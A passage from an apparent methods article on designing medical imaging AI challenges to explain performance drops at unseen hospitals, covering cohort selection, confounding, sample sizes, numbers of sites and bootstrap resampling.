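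| PhysioNet 2019 (sepsis) | Hospital system | Yes | 1 | Up to 40 hourly measurements | None |
| ROBUST-MIS (surgery) | Type of operation | Yes, but only 4 patients | 1 | 17 image features | None for the drop itself |
| MIDOG 2021 (mitoses) | Scanner | Yes | 2, plus 1 that teams saw without labels | Scanner | Scanner |
| MIDOG 2025 (mitoses) | Tissue region, tumour type | No, but hotspots on the same slides | 12 tumour types | Region, tumour, scanner, laboratory | Type of region |
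| FeTS 2022 (brain tumours) | Institution | Yes | 26 | Tumour size; age and scanner only as summaries | None |
| autoPET II | Hospital, tracer, disease, age | Yes | 4 | Hospital, tracer, disease, age | Tracer and disease together |
| autoPET III | Pairing of hospital and tracer | Yes | 2 | Hospital, tracer | Unfamiliar pairing |
| CXR-LT 2026 (chest X-rays) | Hospital and country | Yes | 1 | Findings, image size | None |
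| UUSIC25 (ultrasound) | Hospital and country | Yes | 1 | Body part, task | None |
| COVID-19-20 (CT) | Data source and country | Yes, but only 23 scans | 1 | Lesion volume | None |
| FOMO25 (brain MRI) | Country | No | 1 | Country of the training cases | Total transfer loss, not its cause |

Ten of the twelve challenges had a reference test set, so the lack of one was seldom the main obstacle to explaining a drop. Half had only one unseen cohort, which usually differed from the training data in several ways at once.

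Some designs did isolate a cause, but always one that varied within a single hospital or even a single patient. Researchers assigned one hospital's cases to scanners at random, took three regions from the same slide, or deleted scans from the same patients' records. No design isolated a cause that differs only between hospitals, such as who refers the patients or who labels the images. FeTS had enough hospitals to try but lacked details about individual patients, while ROBUST-MIS had very detailed annotations but only covered operations at one hospital.

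### Insight and deployment challenges

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Mendrik and Aylward (2018) distinguish two kinds of challenge. A deployment challenge tests whether any algorithm solves a stated problem well enough for practical use. An insight challenge investigates what makes algorithms succeed or fail on particular data.

Deployment challenges and insight challenges need different patients. For a deployment challenge, *A Framework for Challenge Design* (Mendrik and Aylward, 2019) recommends a large random sample of the target population, a private leaderboard on held-out data, and a hypothesis test of whether an algorithm meets a clinical requirement. For an insight challenge, organisers can choose patients on purpose. They might pick extreme cases, scans from as many machines as possible, or patients who differ in only one factor. The average score then no longer describes the target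 population.

A single test set can rarely show both how much accuracy algorithms lose at a typical new hospital, which is a deployment question, and why they lose it, which is mostly an insight question. If organisers fill a third of the test set with blurred scans to study blur, the average drop will be larger than at a typical hospital. They can avoid this by choosing some patients at random and others for their blurred scans, and reporting results for the two groups separately.

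Mendrik and Aylward regard insight challenges as qualitative research and warn against drawing quantitative conclusions from them. That seems too strict when organisers have randomised the factor of interest. MIDOG 2021's random assignment gave a usable estimate of the scanner effect in one Dutch hospital's breast cancer cases, although it couldn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Mendrik and Aylward also want the training data to represent the test data in both kinds of challenge. A challenge about unseen cohorts has to break this rule deliberately for every test set except the reference one.

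### A procedure in eight steps

Suppose algorithms that detect brain bleeds on CT scans do worse at small hospitals, and organisers suspect the cause is those hospitals' thicker image slices. They could plan a challenge as follows.

1. Choose the target population and one main question. Here the population might be adults with a suspected bleed at small hospitals in one country, and the question how much of the drop thick slices cause. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what will be new when the algorithm is in use (a patient, a device or a whole centre) before they split any data. Otherwise a result can be very stable and still answer the wrong question. If organisers pool all the hospitals and split the patients at random a hundred times, for example, the scores may hardly vary, but none of the splits tests a new hospital.

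2. Name the factors beforehand. Slice thickness is the main one. Age, size of the bleed, scanner model and the reason for the scan could also explain the drop. Organisers should write down how they will measure each factor and treat anything they think of later as exploratory.

3. Choose cohorts so that the factors don't move together. If every small hospital uses thick slices and every large one uses thin slices, the challenge can't separate slice thickness from hospital size. Organisers should look for small hospitals with thin slices and large ones with thick slices. If they can't find any, they can merge thin slices into thick ones and score the algorithms on both versions of the same scan.

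4. Keep a reference test set. Organisers should choose its patients by the same rules as the unseen ones. It needs to be large, because any error in its score carries over into the drop at every unseen hospital.

5. Standardise the labelling. One blinded panel should label scans from all the hospitals in mixed order. If the hospitals have already labelled their own scans, the panel can relabel a sample to measure the difference.

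6. Record metadata for every patient. The image file usually contains the slice thickness and scanner model, the hospital's records contain age and the reason for the scan, and annotators can measure the bleed. Averages for a whole hospital are not enough.

7. Run containers on hidden data. Teams should get few practice attempts and one final run. Training code, which STOIC2021 collected, would also let the organisers measure transfer loss.

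8. Fix the analysis in advance. The plan should name the metric, the statistical model, the lowest reference score at which a drop is worth interpreting, and the treatment of algorithms that crash. Organisers should run the analysis on simulated scores with known causes to see whether it recovers them. The autoPET III organisers had to replace their planned ranking method after the contest, and a trial of this kind might have revealed the problem earlier.

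Labelling errors can greatly increase the number of cases needed to compare classifiers. Mendrik and Aylward simulated a simple task in which a classifier used one measurement to tell two groups of patients apart. With correct labels, 200 cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04 between two classifiers. When 2% of the training cases had the wrong label, it took about 500. The figures are specific to this small simulation, but they show why adding cases may not be worthwhile if they are carelessly labelled.

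Reporting of hidden test data also needs to be clearer. Reinke and colleagues could not tell whether the test set had remained untouched in 37% of the surgical AI papers they examined from 2023 and 74% of those from 2025. For metrics and rankings, the MICCAI challenges group offers organisers free web tools.

#### Dividing the seen patients

Organisers also have to divide the patients from the training hospitals between the training set and the reference test set. A random split can, by chance, put most of the dark or blurred images, for example, in one set. *CohortFinder* (Fan, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a free tool that reduces this risk. The tool automatically measures aspects of image quality, such as brightness, contrast and noise, and groups patients whose images look alike. It then divides each group between the training and test sets in the proportion the user chooses.

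Fan and colleagues compared these balanced splits with random splits and deliberately bad ones, in which each training set contained only one type of image. The table gives the average F1 score on separate test patients.

| Task | Test patients | Balanced split | Random split | Deliberately bad split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining kidney tubules | 25 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Detecting colon cancer | 21 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
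| Outlining rectal cancer | 10 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Balanced splits had the highest average each time, but they were significantly better than random splits only for rectal cancer, where the test set had just ten patients. The evidence that the tool improves algorithms is therefore modest.

In a challenge, its main use would be to make the reference test set resemble the training set. It can't create an unseen cohort. Fan and colleagues call their separate test patients "external", but they took one patient from each site or scanner and used the rest for development, so most of the sites were already in the development data. The deliberately bad split lets organisers imitate an acquisition shift within their own data and rehearse the analysis before they have any scans from an unseen hospital.

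### Checking for confounding: three age groups on three scanners

A brain MRI benchmark published in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the factors behind a performance drop, even in a large and careful study. In *Benchmarking Generalizability in Deep Learning-Based White Matter Tract Segmentation*, Kwon, Amorosino and Pestilli (2026) trained four networks to outline 61 bundles of nerve fibres. They trained each network separately on three public cohorts (HCP, Cam-CAN and PING) and tested each trained version on all three. The table gives the Dice scores, averaged over the four networks.

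| Trained on | Tested on HCP | Tested on Cam-CAN | Tested on PING |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 0.792 | 0.637 | 0.196 |
| Cam-CAN | 0.661 | 0.674 | 0.481 |
| PING | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.736 |

Most challenges lack the scores on the diagonal for their unseen cohorts. With those scores, organizers can split each drop into difficulty and transfer loss. Networks trained on HCP lost 0.596 on PING, of which 0.056 was difficulty and 0.540 was transfer loss. They lost 0.155 on Cam-CAN, of which 0.118 was difficulty. Networks trained on Cam-CAN scored only 0.013 lower on HCP than on Cam-CAN, despite a transfer loss of 0.131, because HCP was the easier cohort.

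These splits are rough because the training sets differed in size, with about 740 scans in HCP, 200 in Cam-CAN and 76 in PING. Part of the 0.131 therefore comes from less training data, and the 0.540 is probably too low.

The next step is to find out why transfer to PING was so poor. A simple check for confounding is to list the factors and see how they vary across the cohorts.

| Factor | HCP | Cam-CAN | PING |
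|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,057 | 288 | 108 |
| Age | 22 to 35 | 18 to 87 | 3 to 21 |
| Strengths of diffusion signal | Three | More than one, but fewer measurements than HCP | One |
| Scanner and resolution | Differ from the others | Differ from the others | Differ from the others |

Because every factor changes with the cohort, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to any one factor. They still emphasise that performance fell most when networks trained on adults were tested on children. Age can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on Cam-CAN, whose participants were also adults, scored 0.481 on PING, compared with 0.196 for networks trained on the other adult cohort.

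The labels are another possible cause. The researchers produced the reference outlines with software that traced the fibres in each person's own scan, rather than asking experts to draw them. A poorer scan can therefore produce a poorer reference outline, and Kwon and colleagues note that one bundle was more complete in HCP than in the other two cohorts.

The existing data could still partly separate some of these factors. Cam-CAN includes people aged 22 to 35, the same range as HCP, and there are about 58 of them if its ages are evenly spread. Networks trained on HCP have seen none of these people, so testing the networks on this group would show the effect of the new scanner and protocol with age roughly constant. Comparing the results with those for older Cam-CAN participants would show the effect of age with the scanner constant.

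The same approach won't work for young children, because neither adult cohort contains any. Organisers would instead need children and adults scanned on the same machines. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest studies at several sites that use one protocol for all age groups.

### How many patients

Suppose an algorithm classifies 90% of patients correctly in the reference test set and 85% in an unseen cohort. Organisers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, in a test at the 5% level. The number of patients they need in each cohort is

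n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

With 100 patients in each cohort, the 95% interval for the drop is about ±9 points. An observed drop of 5 points would be compatible with anything from a gain of 4 to a loss of 14. The test would miss a real 5-point drop about four times out of five.

Segmentation needs fewer patients because a Dice score contains more information about each patient than a right-or-wrong result. If Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 between patients, about 90 patients in each cohort are enough to detect a drop of 0.05.

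André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found the same pattern across 24 imaging tasks. To estimate the score in a single cohort with a 95% interval of ±0.05, a typical segmentation task needed about 50 patients and a typical classification task about 250. A drop is the difference between two scores, so with two cohorts of these sizes its interval would be about ±0.07. Narrowing that to ±0.05 would require roughly 100 patients per cohort for segmentation and 500 for classification.

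Rare diseases raise the total much further. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that an external test should include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to check predicted risks in detail. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample would need about 5,000 people to include 100 positive cases.

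Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the algorithm and the patients. They recommend calculating the sample size from the expected prevalence, AUC and spread of predicted risks, and provide free software for this. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to measures that depend on a classification cut-off.

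Most challenges are too small to detect very small differences in performance. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), showing that one algorithm is 0.01 more accurate than another takes a test set at least eight times as large as the median of 500 images. A drop of the same size between two cohorts is harder to detect because the cohorts contain different patients, whereas two algorithms can be tested on the same images. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.89 with 80% power would take nearly 15,000 patients in each cohort.

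### How many sites

A large test at one new hospital gives a precise estimate of the performance drop there, but the drop at another hospital may differ. To estimate the average drop across hospitals, organisers need to test at many of them.

Suppose the true drops vary between sites with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if organisers tested an unlimited number of patients at each of four sites, the standard error of the average drop would be 5 / √4 = 2.5 points. A 95% interval would extend 3.18 standard errors, or about 8 points, either side of the average. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because organisers would have to estimate the variation between sites from only four drops.

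The next table adds the uncertainty from a limited number of patients, assuming that the algorithm is 85% accurate at the unseen sites and that the reference score is known exactly.

| Sites | Patients per site | Total patients | 95% interval for the average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | ±9.8 points |
| 4 | 680 | 2,720 | ±8.2 points |
| 4 | Unlimited | – | ±8.0 points |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | ±4.6 points |
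| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | ±3.3 points |
| 32 | 100 | 3,200 | ±2.2 points |

Going from 400 to 2,720 patients at four sites barely narrows the interval, while spreading the original 400 over 16 sites halves it. Each extra hospital brings contracts, software problems and delays, as FeTS showed, so 16 sites will usually cost more than four even with the same number of patients. But if the aim is to draw conclusions about hospitals in general, the money is better spent on more sites than on more patients.

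With 25 patients per site, the results for individual hospitals would be very uncertain. Organisers who want to find the hospitals where performance is weak, and not just estimate the average, need more patients at each.

### How many factors

The number of sites also limits how many causes an analysis can separate. In this invented example, four unseen cohorts differ from the training data in five ways. "Yes" means the factor applies to the whole cohort.

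| Cohort | Drop in points | New scanner | Children | Coarse images | Different labellers | Advanced disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| 3 | 7 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | 5 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Effects, explanation A | – | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Effects, explanation B | – | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations fit perfectly. In cohort 2, for example, the effects of the new scanner and of the children add up to 1 + 7 = 8 in explanation A and 5 + 3 = 8 in explanation B. Yet the scanner hardly matters in A and is the largest cause in B. Infinitely many other solutions also fit, because the four drops give only four equations for five unknown effects. Statisticians call such effects "not identifiable". Testing more patients would measure the four drops more precisely but wouldn't add an equation.

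Statistical software may still print an answer. Some programs leave out a factor without making it obvious, and others return the solution with the smallest effects, but neither choice is evidence about the cause.

Organisers need fewer factors than cohorts to estimate each factor's effect, but this doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Suppose they study only one factor, which applies to two of the four cohorts, and the drops vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval for the factor's effect is then about ±22 points. With ten cohorts that have the factor and ten that don't, it is about ±5 points.

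Factors that vary between patients within a hospital, such as age, are much easier to study. Organisers with few sites should therefore try to make factors that differ between hospitals vary within them too, for instance by choosing hospitals that use two scanners or by scanning some patients twice.

#### Why more algorithms don't help

A challenge with 50 algorithms and four unseen cohorts has 200 drops to analyse, but all the algorithms meet the same combinations of factors, so adding algorithms doesn't help separate the factors' effects. In the example, each algorithm would have its own four equations with its own five unknown effects. Averaging across algorithms would leave four average drops from which to estimate five average effects.

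The extra algorithms also make the average drop only slightly more certain, because they all process the same patients. Suppose drops have a standard deviation of 5 points between sites and a correlation of 0.8 between algorithms. With four sites, the standard error of the average drop is 2.5 points for one algorithm and 2.2 points when averaged over 50 algorithms.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they train one algorithm several times. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) reports tests on 26 patients, with the training repeated from different random starting points. It counts the repeated results only as evidence of how stable the training was, because repeating the training added no patients.

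Comparing more algorithms helps answer questions about algorithms, such as whether one type of network tends to lose less performance than another. It can also show that a failure is widespread rather than one team's error.

### Resampling by patient and site

As the ROBUST-MIS data showed, a bootstrap that ignores how cases are grouped gives intervals that are too narrow. The narrowing can be much greater than it was there. Reinke and colleagues found that, in a dataset of 45 surgical videos, the interval for recognising surgical actions became 13.3 times as wide when they drew whole videos first and then frames within them.

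To estimate the uncertainty in a performance drop, organisers can resample patients from the reference test set, then unseen sites, then patients within those sites, keeping all of a patient's images together. They then calculate the drop and repeat this a few thousand times. If the training hospitals are also a sample from a larger group, organisers should resample those hospitals before the reference patients. To compare two algorithms, they should score both on the same resampled patients each time.

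Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested such methods on simulated data with several texts per person. Drawing people and then their texts worked better than drawing people alone when each person had a moderate number of texts, but gave intervals that were too wide when each had only a few. The equivalent in a medical challenge would be patients with only one or two images each, so drawing whole patients is the better choice there.

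Anglin also found that formulas for such data need two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the small number of groups. In the example with four sites of 100 patients, patients at the same site resemble each other slightly, so the 400 provide about as much information as 138 independent patients. Using 138 in an ordinary formula gives ±6 points. Also correcting for the small number of sites gives the correct ±9.8.

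The bootstrap doesn't make the second correction by itself. With four sites and unlimited patients, it would give an interval of roughly ±4 points, half the ±8 calculated above. When there are so few sites, organisers should use the formula, or publish the drop at each site and make no claim about hospitals in general.

The choice of bootstrap method also matters. André and colleagues found that the percentile version, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled results, was the most reliable overall. The more elaborate BCa version often did better for averages in small samples but failed badly for medians. BCa is the default in the Python library SciPy, so an organiser who reports median Dice scores with the default setting could publish confidence intervals that greatly understate the uncertainty.
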